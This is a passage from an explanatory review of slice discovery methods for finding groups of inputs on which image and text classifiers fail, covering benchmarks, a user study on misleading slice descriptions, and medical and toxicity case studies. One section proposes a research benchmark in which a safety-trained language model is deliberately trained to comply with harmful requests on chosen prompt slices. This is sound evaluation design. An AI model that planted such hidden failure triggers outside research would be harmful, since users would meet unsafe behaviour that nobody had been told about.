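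Plumb and colleagues repeated the experiment with COCO, a collection of everyday photos with hand-labeled objects. The classifiers had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. Some planted slices were broad, such as zebras, and others specific, such as elephants with people. Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50% because the task was harder, but the discovery rates still fell sharply. The rates fell less in a smaller test on OpenImages, another photo collection, where each planted slice was a type of bird and a method had to cover only 30% of the slice.

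| Method | SpotCheck | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

A false discovery rate cannot be calculated for the photos, because the classifiers may have error slices that nobody planted. Plumb and colleagues warn against treating the SpotCheck rates as estimates of how well the methods work on realistic images.

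Spotlight beat Domino on SpotCheck's drawn shapes but lost to it on COCO's photos. This is partly because Domino uses CLIP, which probably represents photos better than drawn shapes. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the classifier's last layer instead, its discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80, about the same as Spotlight's.

### Several slices at once

As the number of planted slices in SpotCheck rose from one to three, all four methods had lower discovery rates and higher false discovery rates. Every method except Spotlight also did worse on more specific slices. All four had trouble with slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

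On COCO, the effects of the number of slices and their specificity were hard to separate because classifiers often failed to learn specific slices, especially when Plumb and colleagues tried to plant several. Of the slices that classifiers did learn, 54% were specific when there was one per classifier and 40% when there were three. To separate the effects, Plumb and colleagues trained one set of classifiers with only broad slices and another with a single slice each, and both trends held.

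The number of weaknesses matters because a real model is likely to have more than one. Plumb and colleagues also cite earlier research in which repairing one error slice often made a classifier worse on others. A developer who has found only one slice could cause that damage without noticing.

Much of the difficulty came from merging, where a method puts several true slices in one group. Plumb and colleagues looked at the slices that each method missed and recorded what had happened to the images in them:

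| Method | Merged with another true slice | In a group with too many unrelated images | In a correct group, but with too little of the slice covered | Not returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 57% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Barlow | 39% | 44% | 15% | 2% |
| Domino | 36% | 24% | 38% | 0% |
| Spotlight | 33% | 4% | 46% | 13% |

PlaneSpot missed the fewest slices, so its 57% doesn't mean that it merges slices more often than the other methods overall. But merging is a serious problem for anyone who has to name the failures. A group that combines orange squares beside text with blue squares on a gray background may consist entirely of errors, so nobody could tell from its high error rate that two slices had been merged. A person looking for one shared feature would find nothing more specific than "squares".

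### Tuning with the answer key

Each method's results depend strongly on its settings. Plumb and colleagues tuned one main setting per method on 20 separate classifiers, using the planted slices as the answer key. Domino's discovery rate was 0.48 with $\gamma=5$, 0.72 with $\gamma=10$ and 0.60 with $\gamma=20$. The 24-point difference between $\gamma=5$ and $\gamma=10$ is larger than the gap between Domino and Spotlight in the main SpotCheck results. Spotlight's discovery rate was 0.88 when each region had to contain at least 1% or 2% of the total weight, but less than 0.50 when the minimum was 0.5% or 4%.

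Barlow scored only 0.07 with a three-level decision tree and 0.48 with the 11-level tree used for the main results. The deeper tree's rules can have up to 11 conditions on numerical features, so they would be much harder for a person to interpret.

The true error slices in a real classifier are unknown, so they can't be used to tune a slice discovery method. Average scores can also hide differences between settings. Spotlight scored nearly the same overall at 1% and 2%, but the two settings differed in how well they found slices with five, six or seven attributes. There may be no single setting that finds every error slice in a model.

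### Why the rankings reverse

dcbench is a public collection based on Domino's planted slices. Each problem comes with a trained classifier, its predictions and internal activations, CLIP embeddings, and labels for the planted slices. Yu and colleagues counted 886 available problems (520 with correlation slices, 118 with rare slices and 248 with noisy labels) and used them to test MCSD, their method based on neighbor graphs. PlaneSpot, the best of the four methods on SpotCheck, came last on all three types. The figures are precision-at-10:

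| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

The way the researchers planted the slices may explain part of the reversal. SpotCheck mislabels every training image in a slice, so the classifier must learn to recognize the slice to give it the opposite answer. Its last layer probably then separates the slice from other images, which helps PlaneSpot and Spotlight. A classifier that has seen only a few examples of a rare subclass is less likely to represent it separately. PlaneSpot also may not have used the last layer on dcbench, because Yu and colleagues describe using CLIP embeddings for the image methods in their main experiments. Running PlaneSpot on dcbench with the classifier's own last layer would help settle this.

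SpotCheck's planted failures are also more severe than Domino's. Its classifiers fail on nearly every image in a planted slice and almost none outside it, while Domino's problems require an accuracy gap of only 10 points. A gap that small could hurt PlaneSpot, which ranks groups by error rate times number of errors. A planted slice of 50 images with a 60% error rate would score 18, below an ordinary group of 1,000 images with a 25% error rate, which would score 62.5. With SpotCheck's error rates, the planted slice would score about 50 and the ordinary group about 0.1. The ranking matters because Yu and colleagues mainly examine the worst slice that each method returns.

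The benchmarks also use different criteria. SpotCheck measures whether a method found most of every slice, and PlaneSpot can return several groups that together cover one slice. Precision-at-10 scores only the top of a single group. Yu and colleagues compared the methods on only one planted slice per classifier, the slice on which that classifier did worst. This resembles the part of the COCO experiment where each classifier had one broad slice. Domino beat PlaneSpot in that part, but PlaneSpot did better when classifiers had several slices.

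Yu and colleagues chose the worst slice because some of the planted slices in dcbench aren't error slices. The classifier did better on a number of the planted slices than on the data as a whole. A method is right to ignore such a slice, but an evaluation that includes the slice would count this as a miss.

Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same method. Wang and colleagues, who used all 1,235 problems, report a precision-at-10 for Domino on photos of 0.40 for rare slices, 0.45 for correlation slices and 0.60 for noisy labels. Yu and colleagues report 0.525, 0.362 and 0.517. InfEmbed scored 0.65, 0.55 and 0.67 in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which looks better than MCSD's results in Yu and colleagues' comparison, but the two methods didn't face the same test. In each paper, the researchers' own method also came first. The agreement between papers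 on what makes the task hard is better evidence than any of the rankings.

### What planted slices can't show

Real training data rarely contain a group in which every label is wrong. Plumb and colleagues used this method because gentler ones often failed to produce the intended errors. They tried several on 50 classifiers for drawn shapes:

| Change to the training images in the slice | Classifiers that learned all the intended errors |
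|---|---|
| Mislabel about half | 36 of 50 |
| Mislabel about 30% | 5 of 50 |
| Leave them out entirely | 0 of 50 |

Classifiers trained without any images from the planted slices still performed well on those slices. A gap in the training data therefore doesn't always cause a failure, at least when the images are simple. This result also means SpotCheck provides little evidence about error slices caused by missing data, which are probably common in practice.

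Even complete mislabeling didn't always plant the intended errors in classifiers trained on photos. Plumb and colleagues counted an error as learned only if the share of target objects the classifier recognized was at least 20 percentage points lower inside the slice than outside it. By this standard, 25 of the 90 COCO classifiers didn't learn every intended error, so the analysis excludes them. Errors on narrow slices were harder to plant, so the remaining 65 classifiers had a larger share of broad slices, which favors methods that are good at finding those.

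Even when a classifier is confirmed to do badly on a planted slice, the slice may not describe the failure correctly. A classifier might do badly on "elephants with people" only because it fails when the people are riding the elephants. If COCO has no label for riding, a method that correctly identified this narrower group could get a low score. Yu and colleagues also point out that planted slices can only use attributes that someone has labeled. The experiments therefore show how well methods recover patterns people had already thought of, whereas slice discovery is meant to find patterns they hadn't.

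Domino's 36% and the COCO discovery rates count only planted slices, so they can understate a method's performance by leaving out real, unplanted problems it also found. Planting failures is still the usual test, and Konforti and colleagues also judge CB-SLICE by how well it recovers known failures.

### Planting failures in a language model

A similar benchmark for a safety-trained language model would start with prompts whose attributes are all known. For example, eight attributes with two values each (such as direct question or fiction, and English or Zulu) give 256 combinations, or 5,120 prompts at 20 per combination. A planted slice that fixed three attributes would contain 640 of these prompts, and one that fixed five would contain 160.

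The next step would be to train the model to fail on the chosen slices. The equivalent of mislabeling is to add training examples in which the model complies with harmful requests from one slice, or refuses benign requests from another. The benchmark should include both kinds of error, because a method might find one more easily than the other. It should also include slices where the model fails only some of the time, since a method that finds near-total failures may miss these.

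Researchers could imitate more natural causes of failure by making refusal examples rare for some slices, or by writing nearly all refusal examples as direct questions in English. The SpotCheck results suggest that this might not reliably produce the intended failures. A language model could learn to refuse in Zulu without seeing any Zulu refusal examples, just as the image classifiers handled shapes missing from their training data. Researchers would have to test every model on new prompts and record which failures it had actually learned.

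They would also need a copy of the model without the planted failures. Language models already have weaknesses, and training a model to comply with one kind of harmful request might make it comply with others. Comparing the two copies on all 256 combinations would show which failures the training caused, including any outside the planted slices. Failures that both copies share should also go into the answer key, because otherwise a method that found them would appear to have made false discoveries.

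Judges create a problem that the image benchmarks don't have. If a judge often mistakes safe Zulu replies for unsafe ones, a method could return "requests in Zulu" as an error slice even though the model did nothing wrong. An early version of the benchmark could avoid this by using a harmless rule, such as never stating the price of an invented product, because a simple program can check whether a reply contains the price. This would also avoid training a model to give dangerous answers. A later version with real harmful requests and an ordinary judge would show how much the judge's mistakes reduce accuracy.

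Each model should have several planted slices, and some models should be set aside for tuning. The slices should be arbitrary combinations of attributes, so that a language model used to name the failures can't list them from memory, as it might with published weaknesses.

Scoring should cover the descriptions as well as the groups. Suppose a model states the price whenever a request is both in Zulu and framed as fiction, and a method describes the failure as "requests framed as fiction". Half of the fictional requests are in English, and the model handles those correctly, so the description's group-wide failure rate is only 50%. The method could still score 100% on precision-at-10 by returning ten fictional requests in Zulu.

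## A user study of whether coherent slices describe real failures

Experiments with planted slices mostly score groups of images, but developers act on descriptions. Suppose engineers look at a slice of dashcam photos and conclude that their model misses stop signs in snow. They might collect more snowy footage or delay the launch in cold regions. If the model handles snow well, they have wasted the effort, and retraining could make the model worse on other images. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether the descriptions people write after looking at slices are true of the model.

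Earlier papers had rarely checked whether coherent slices describe real failures. Researchers usually looked at the top few images in each slice and described what those images had in common. Singla and colleagues went further and asked data scientists to interpret slices, but didn't verify the answers.

### How the study worked

The study used a model with no planted failures, a small network (ResNet-18) trained to detect objects in COCO's everyday photos. Johnson and colleagues randomly picked five types of object from those the model detected at least half the time: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Every image in a slice contained the object, so every error was a miss. For each type, they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four random samples of misses as a baseline, for a total of 60 slices.

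Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source they came from. Three students saw each slice. For each one, they saw the slice's top 20 images, with the misses outlined in red, and 40 random images of the same object. They described the group on which the model seemed to fail, marked the images that fit, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. People in a pilot had often combined two groups in one answer, such as silhouetted giraffes and giraffes with a striped animal, so the instructions asked for a single group.

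This produced 180 failure descriptions, which Johnson and colleagues call hypotheses. To test one, let $D$ be all the images of the object and $\Phi$ all those that fit the description. For a model $f$, the performance gap is

$$\text{Gap}(f,\Phi)=(\text{accuracy of }f\text{ on }D)-(\text{accuracy of }f\text{ on }\Phi)$$

A description counts as correct if the model's detection rate on photos that match it is more than 20 percentage points below its overall rate for that object. For example, if the model detects 83% of all giraffes, "people feeding a giraffe" is correct only if the model detects fewer than 63% of the giraffes in photos of people feeding them.

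Nobody had labeled which photos show people feeding giraffes, so the researchers estimated the accuracy gap from a sample. They ranked the photos by CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that fit. Labelers followed written rules for borderline cases. For instance, a photo of people feeding a giraffe had to include a person, and either the person or the giraffe had to be holding food. The labelers didn't know which source a description came from or how often the model had failed on the photos. For comparison, the researchers measured accuracy on the 100 photos closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of a giraffe". They dropped descriptions with fewer than 15 matching photos, which left 136 descriptions (138 according to the appendix).

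### What the students got right

| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Images that fit the description, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

Domino's lead over random misses was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's lead and the difference between Domino and PlaneSpot ($p=0.059$) were not. The ranking stayed the same at every threshold up to 50 points, although PlaneSpot had found more of the planted slices in COCO photos.

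Someone who looks at 20 random misses and names a feature that many of them share will be right about a third of the time. Domino improved on this baseline by 38 percentage points and PlaneSpot by 14.

The students found slices from both methods easier to describe than random misses. The two methods were about equal in ease of description and in the number of matching images, so measuring only coherence would have shown little difference between them. But about half of the descriptions written from PlaneSpot slices were wrong.

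Johnson and colleagues then checked whether descriptions that fit more of a slice were more often correct, using only the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and found that they were not. The number of matching images had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the size of the gap and 0.06 with correctness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Among descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from the two methods.

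The study had fewer than 90 descriptions, so it could have missed a weak relationship. The measured correlation was 0.06, but the true value could plausibly be as high as about 0.27. Even then, the number of matching images would be a poor way to tell true descriptions from false ones.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

An example from Plumb and colleagues, "zebras with people", shows how this can happen. A model gets 90% of these pictures right. Suppose there are 200 of them, so the model is wrong on 20. A slice discovery method searches for errors and returns those 20. Every picture in the slice shows a zebra with people, and the model failed on every one, so a reader concludes that the model always fails on zebras with people, when it actually fails on one in ten. If the model gets 85% of all zebra pictures right, the group isn't an error slice, because the model does 5 points better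 on it than on zebras in general.

The slice is perfectly coherent and the conclusion is false, because coherence and correctness depend on different fractions:

$$\text{coherence}=\frac{\text{images in the slice that fit}}{\text{all images in the slice}}=\frac{20}{20}=100\%$$

$$\text{group-wide failure rate}=\frac{\text{errors among images that fit}}{\text{all images that fit}}=\frac{20}{200}=10\%$$

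The 180 correct predictions count only in the second fraction, and the reader never sees them. If the model had been right on only 5 pictures of zebras with people instead of 180, the slice would have looked the same, but the failure rate for the whole group would have been 80%.

Johnson and colleagues weren't surprised by their result, because the methods are designed to return slices with many errors. Domino's exponent $\gamma$ and PlaneSpot's use of the classifier's confidence both make errors cluster together, so a slice can be an unrepresentative sample of the group it seems to show.

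Common features can mislead a reader even without this selection. If 60% of zebra pictures show grass, then about 12 of 20 random misses will show grass even if grass has no effect on the model.

Newer methods still use coherence to decide which slices deserve attention. In 2026, Konforti and colleagues ranked CB-SLICE's slices by a score that combines how consistently the model makes the same mistake within a slice and how similar the members' concept values are. The score also penalizes very small slices. CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so a model's successes on similar images don't affect the ranking.

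### Readers disagree about what a slice shows

All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the slices, each student gave a different description. Everyone who saw one PlaneSpot slice described it as broccoli on pizza, but those who saw another gave three different descriptions.

Some of this disagreement is about details. Two annotators compared the descriptions under strict instructions. "Children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" counted as different because some photos fit only the second, though the two groups would overlap heavily. The annotators also disagreed with each other on 22 of the 120 pairs. Johnson and colleagues treated a pair as equivalent if either annotator did, so requiring both to agree would have lowered the 25% figure.

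People also disagree when they start with a description and look for examples. *Errudite* (Wu, 2019), which presents a tool for analyzing the errors of language systems, found substantial ambiguity in published error analyses. When users tried to reproduce one error category from its published description, their groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. The reported share of errors in a category can therefore depend heavily on who sorts them.

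Disagreement about how to describe a slice can be useful if someone tests the alternatives. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several candidate descriptions of the same slice. Developers would then have several claims to check, whereas one person working alone might stop at a false description.

### How far the result reaches

The percentages depend on how the researchers chose the photos. CLIP favors clear, typical views. The model detected 88% of the broccoli in the 100 photos closest to "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% of the broccoli in the whole test set. That is why the main analysis compares one CLIP sample with another. Johnson and colleagues also tried two other approaches, with these shares of correct descriptions:

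| Photos that fit the description | Compared with | All | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the description | Photos closest to the object's name | 51% | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Closest to the description | All photos of the object | 37% | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Closer to the description than to the object's name | All photos of the object | 68% | 89% | 67% | 48% |

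In a small trial, 75% of the photos retrieved by the approach in the last row matched the description, compared with 48% for the usual ranking. But the model also did worse on the matching photos this approach found, so more descriptions passed. The order of the three sources never changed, and coherence remained unrelated to correctness, so those two findings are more reliable than any single percentage.

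The photos came from the test set that the methods had searched. Some may have appeared in the slices, which would tend to make descriptions look more accurate than they were. The study also left out descriptions with few matching photos, so it provides little evidence about rare groups.

The participants were all students, and they interpreted the errors of one small model on five familiar objects. Radiologists might interpret slices of X-rays more accurately than students interpret photos of skis, or they might disagree even more than the students did. The students also saw only 20 images per slice, and several wanted to see the model's results on more images before answering.

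Later user studies have mostly not tested whether slices lead to true descriptions. Chen and colleagues recorded only the preferences of four practitioners, who all preferred HiBug2 to the original HiBug for coherence, coverage, usefulness and user experience. *CLEAR* (2025), which introduces a tool for analyzing language-model errors, includes a questionnaire on how much users trust the tool's output.

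Trust and confidence can be poor guides to accuracy. In *VLSlice*, Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023) had 22 people look for biases in CLIP, such as which people it rates as looking more like a CEO. Some used a plain list of images sorted by that rating, and others used VLSlice, an interface that groups similar images. The list users rated the coherence of their own slices 5.1 out of 7 on average, not far below the VLSlice users' 5.6. But annotators were much worse at spotting images that didn't belong in the list users' slices than in the VLSlice users' slices. For example, many list users gave the name "formal wear" to slices that contained only men in suits.

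### Showing counterexamples

Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should show users examples that contradict their description. Such examples could counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which studies this bias in language models, describes a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" and tests only triples like 8-10-12 will get a yes every time and never learn that the guess is wrong.

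A reader can check whether "zebras with people" is false or too broad by looking at more photos that fit it, because those include the 180 that the model got right. Checking whether a description is too narrow requires photos that don't fit it. For example, if a model misses zebras that are partly hidden by anything, "zebras partly hidden by people" would pass the 20-point test, but a developer who collected only photos with people might fix only part of the problem.

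VLSlice shows users clusters that look similar to their slice but get the opposite response from CLIP. One participant started with "formal wear", realized from these clusters that the slice was really "men in suits", and then searched for women's formal clothing as a separate slice. In a similar case, CLIP rated masculine-looking people with glasses as more like a CEO, but the counterexamples showed that it rated feminine-looking people with glasses as less like one.

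These cases are encouraging, but the study compared whole interfaces, so the benefit of counterexamples alone is unknown. VLSlice users made larger and more coherent slices. Annotators thought they missed only 2.1 fewer images on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Users were also looking for associations in CLIP, not errors with known correct answers.

Counterexamples can also help a language model write descriptions. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IntegrAI, which finds regions of an embedding where people should change how much they rely on a model. A language model describes each region, then revises the description after seeing examples that resemble the description but lie outside the region.

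In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested this and other methods on language models' wrong answers to math problems and exam questions. They first used the datasets' own labels, such as the skill a problem requires, to find groups with a high error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones across the whole group. Zebras with people would have a ratio of 20/180, or 0.11, well below their cutoff of 0.5.

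A language model then rated how closely each method's descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). IntegrAI's best average was 3.25. D5, a method that contrasts wrong answers with right ones, reached 3.43. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common reached 4.47, and a method that first clustered the questions and then asked about each cluster reached 4.53. This is evidence that counterexamples don't automatically improve descriptions. But the rating measures only how well a method recovers known groups, so it doesn't penalize false descriptions, which counterexamples should help to remove.

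Stringham and colleagues also studied whether descriptions help people predict a language model's mistakes. Twenty people decided whether they would use the model for each of a set of exam questions, then learned descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and tried again. Eighteen got better at anticipating its failures. Participants saw the same questions twice and the study had no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the gain.

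The results also varied by subject. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. In the subjects where people got worse, they seemed to apply descriptions that didn't clearly fit the questions. Even a true description can mislead if people disagree about which inputs it covers.

### Checking descriptions immediately

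One student in the study by Johnson and colleagues wanted to retrieve other images while writing a description, to check how good it was. AdaVision, the tool from Gao and colleagues, lets users do this by typing a description and seeing how the model does on new images in the same session. Users rated the difficulty of finding problems at 3.1 out of 5 with the full tool and 4.1 with a version that only searched for images matching their words.

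AdaVision looks for pictures similar to earlier failures and shows likely failures first. This helps users find problems, but the pictures they see can exaggerate how often the model fails, just as a slice can. A fair check of the failure rate needs a separate sample that the tool hasn't skewed toward errors, like the one Gao and colleagues used to compare AdaVision with Domino.

Checked descriptions can help repair a model. Gao and colleagues retrained the stronger of their two image classifiers on 600 pictures from 30 groups that AdaVision's users had described. Its accuracy on new pictures from those groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while training on the same number of generic pictures of the objects raised it to 82.5%. The descriptions therefore accounted for a little under half of the improvement.

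*EvalRx* (2026), a system for diagnosing large general-purpose models, describes patterns in a model's errors as one to three claims that a test could prove wrong. For example, a claim that the model underuses short sounds must also specify which recordings require the model to hear a short sound, which change to the recording should alter its answer and in what direction, and which statistical test to use.

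### Gathering every example that fits

The most direct way to avoid the zebra mistake is to find all the images of zebras with people, including those the model got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemSlicer, which does this for text. A user who suspects that a toxicity classifier does badly on comments about Muslims enters the word "Muslim". SemSlicer turns the word into a yes-or-no question, has a strong language model answer it for a few examples, and gives those examples with their answers to a cheaper model that labels the whole dataset.

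A keyword search would miss many relevant texts. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location, and searching for a longer list of phrases found 65%. SemSlicer took about 15 minutes to label 6,000 comments. Its best fully automatic version cost $1.70 per description, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups in four datasets, including datasets of hate speech and toxic comments. The models were classifiers, so the results don't cover chatbots. SemSlicer's groups matched the existing labels only moderately well, with an average F1 score of 0.72. F1 combines the share of collected texts that belong in the group with the share of the group's texts that were collected, and a perfect score is 1. SemSlicer still identified all seven groups on which the classifiers did significantly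 worse than average, with one false alarm.

Imperfect groups can still be useful because wrongly included texts often only weaken the result. SemSlicer's group of comments about women had an F1 score of 0.43. The toxicity classifier was 89.4% accurate on that group, compared with 87.3% on the comments human annotators had labeled as about women and 93.5% on all comments. Using SemSlicer's group instead of the human-labeled one therefore shrank the gap from overall accuracy by about a third, from 6.2 to 4.1 points, but the gap remained significant. Under a fixed rule like the 20-point threshold, a similar reduction could make a true description look false.

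The human labels weren't perfect either. Yang and colleagues examined 40 comments that SemSlicer had apparently included by mistake and judged that 24 of them did belong. Many of those 24 referred to their topic indirectly, such as by mentioning "scripture" in a comment about Christianity.

Seeing the full group can also change what a user wants to ask. In a case study with one researcher, SemSlicer collected texts about gender, but many of them only contained words like "he" or "she". The researcher realized they were actually interested in power imbalances between people, and SemSlicer collected new groups for that description in seven minutes.

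## Case studies of naturally occurring errors, from faces to toxic comments

In most case studies, researchers run a slice discovery method on an ordinary model, without a list of its true error groups to check against, and report what the members of each slice seem to share. This can show that a group of errors exists and that the method can find it, but not how many groups it missed or how often its descriptions are wrong.

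### Faces, camera views and night scenes

Yu and colleagues tried MCSD, their neighbor-graph method, on three kinds of images. They trained one classifier to detect blond hair in CelebA's celebrity portraits and another to tell ill patients from healthy ones in CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They also trained a detector to find pedestrians and traffic lights in BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. They ran MCSD on each category separately and looked at random images from the worst slice.

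| Category | Overall score | Score on MCSD's slice | What the sampled images shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 76.4% | 33.8% | Men |
| Not blond hair | 98.2% | 75.7% | Women in vintage styles |
| Ill patients | 45.5% | 31.5% | Frontal view |
| Healthy patients | 91.0% | 63.3% | Left lateral view |
| Pedestrians | 71.4% | 53.8% | Night |
| Traffic lights | 69.2% | 57.3% | Night |

The scores for portraits and X-rays are accuracies. Those for driving scenes are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and raises fewer false alarms.

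"Blond men" is the best supported of these descriptions. Yu and colleagues also report that the classifier was only 37.8% accurate on the worst group defined by CelebA's own labels. Researchers usually form four such groups from hair color and sex. Most blond people in the collection are women, and the classifier recognizes 76.4% of all blond people, so the worst group would have to be the blond men. The classifier would then fail on about 62% of blond men, close to its 66% failure rate on MCSD's slice. Its accuracy on Domino's slice (34.6%) was almost the same as on MCSD's, but Domino's slice mixed men and women, so a person would have had more trouble naming it.

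The description "frontal view" is much weaker. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used an extended version of the same X-ray collection, and 85% of its test images were frontal. If the same is true of the ill patients in MCSD's case study, then even if the classifier had been right about every other image, its accuracy on frontal views would have been about 36%, only 10 points below its overall accuracy on ill patients. In that case, frontal views as a whole can't meet the user study's 20-point standard for an error slice. MCSD may have found a real problem that affects some frontal images, but the description doesn't identify it.

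Lateral views and night scenes are more plausible, because a smaller group can differ more from the average. But the scores in the table cover only the images MCSD picked, so they don't show how the models perform on all lateral views of healthy patients or all night scenes.

Yu and colleagues also used the descriptions to choose extra training images, and compared the results with adding the same number of random images:

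| Extra training images | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Random | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| Chosen with the descriptions | 59.8% | 70.1% |

The gain on X-rays may have come simply from adding more images of ill patients, rather than from the choice of camera views. The classifier's accuracy figures imply that only about 10% of the test images show ill patients, so the random additions probably contained few of them. The chosen images were frontal views of ill patients and lateral views of healthy ones. If 85% of the images in both categories are frontal, more than a third of the chosen images showed ill patients. A classifier that misses most ill patients would probably improve with more examples of them from any angle. A fairer comparison would have added random images with the same shares of ill and healthy patients.

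### Explaining gaps in medical imaging

Olesen and colleagues used slice discovery to look for the cause of a known difference in how well X-ray classifiers perform on men and women. They clustered images with and without a disease separately, then ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the classifier's confidence and the truth. A predicted 90% chance of disease scores 0.01 if the patient has it and 0.81 if not. They then compared the best and worst clusters.

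For collapsed lungs, the comparison suggested that the classifier was relying on chest drains. It rated a collapsed lung as more likely when a drain was visible, whether or not the lung had collapsed. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women, so this shortcut could affect the sexes differently. That would explain why the gap mostly disappeared in the team's balancing test, where the same share of men and women had drains.

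The same method also turned up a shortcut that nobody had reported. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, the researchers noticed that the best and worst clusters seemed to differ in how many images showed ECG cables, the wires of a heart monitor. They labeled 100 images from each cluster:

| Patients | Images with cables, worst cluster | Images with cables, best cluster |
|---|---|---|
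| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

One would expect this pattern if the classifier treated cables as a sign of disease, because it would then wrongly flag healthy patients with cables and miss sick patients without them. Looking at the best cluster also reduces the risk of the zebra mistake, because it shows cases the classifier handled well. But Olesen and colleagues didn't repeat the balancing test for cables, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. They labeled the images themselves, without medical expertise, and warn that other shortcuts may be invisible to the human eye.

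Labeling only 400 images was enough to find out that cables might matter, which is more practical than marking cables in the whole collection.

Other medical studies have found groups with striking error rates that are harder to interpret. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang et al., 2025) removed the correct labels from Domino's clustering step so that hospitals could use the method on undiagnosed images. A skin cancer classifier was only 5% accurate on one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, so it must have called nearly all the benign ones malignant. However, the clustering gave predictions a very high weight ($\gamma=50$). In a collection where cancer is rare, a group made up mostly of "malignant" predictions will tend to have low accuracy. The false alarms are real, but grouping images largely by prediction makes them look more concentrated.

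The same issue affects the 2026 study by Bissoto and colleagues, which tested a classifier for enlarged hearts. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on patient records and image labels. In the worst group, the classifier detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other patients. The members of that group mainly had a positive prediction in common, so this description adds little to the predictions a developer already has.

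Bissoto and colleagues compared every group with dozens of recorded attributes, including age, sex, other diseases and camera view, but seven of the 15 descriptions still include the word "unknown". The classifier's detection rates for enlarged hearts differed by 24 points between two groups with similar profiles, both with many medical devices in the images. An unrecorded attribute may explain the difference, although the rate for the smaller group is uncertain by 18 points either way. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes a related criticism of slice discovery in medicine, that the groups it finds may mean little to a clinician.

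Clusters can also change with the random starting point. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, which studies errors on heart ultrasounds, therefore repeats the clustering with different starting points and settings and combines the results.

### Toxic comments that a classifier missed

Most of the evidence on text about harm comes from toxicity classifiers. Yu and colleagues ran MCSD on CivilComments, a collection of 244,436 online comments, with a BERT-based classifier. The classifier caught 61.2% of all toxic comments but only 25.2% of those in the slice MCSD found. It caught 46.3% in PlaneSpot's slice, 48.6% in Spotlight's and 56.1% in Domino's.

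To describe the slice, the researchers gave ChatGPT ten random comments from it and ten from all the toxic comments, and asked for the main difference between the two lists. ChatGPT answered that the slice's comments contained detailed historical and ethical discussions that criticized conservatism and defended marginalized groups. The researchers read those ten comments in full and agreed that most were positive about minorities. They concluded that the classifier tends to treat such comments as harmless even when they are toxic.

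This possibility is interesting because researchers have more often worried about the opposite error. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on keeping toxicity classifiers up to date, cites earlier findings that such classifiers wrongly flag comments that mention particular identities or use a dialect. But the evidence for the new description is thin.

Ten comments are a small sample. If half the slice defended marginalized groups, a random ten could easily contain from two to eight such comments. Any two lists of ten will also differ in some way, and ChatGPT, when asked for "the main difference", may name one even if the lists differ only by chance. Yu and colleagues could have checked for this by giving ChatGPT two random lists of toxic comments and seeing whether its answer sounded just as convincing.

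The comments also fit the description unevenly. In the openings that the paper prints, one comment praises the diversity of the Kingdom of Hawaii, another criticizes racism in the Catholic Church, and a third defends transgender people. But another insults the intelligence of a leader of "libs", which is hardly criticism of conservatism, and one makes a joke about a cartoon character. "Insults that contain no slurs" might describe some of these comments better. The researchers had already seen ChatGPT's answer when they read the comments, so they may have been more likely to notice what supported it.

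Some of the labels may be wrong too. If people marked a comment as toxic because they disagreed with it, the classifier could be right to call it harmless.

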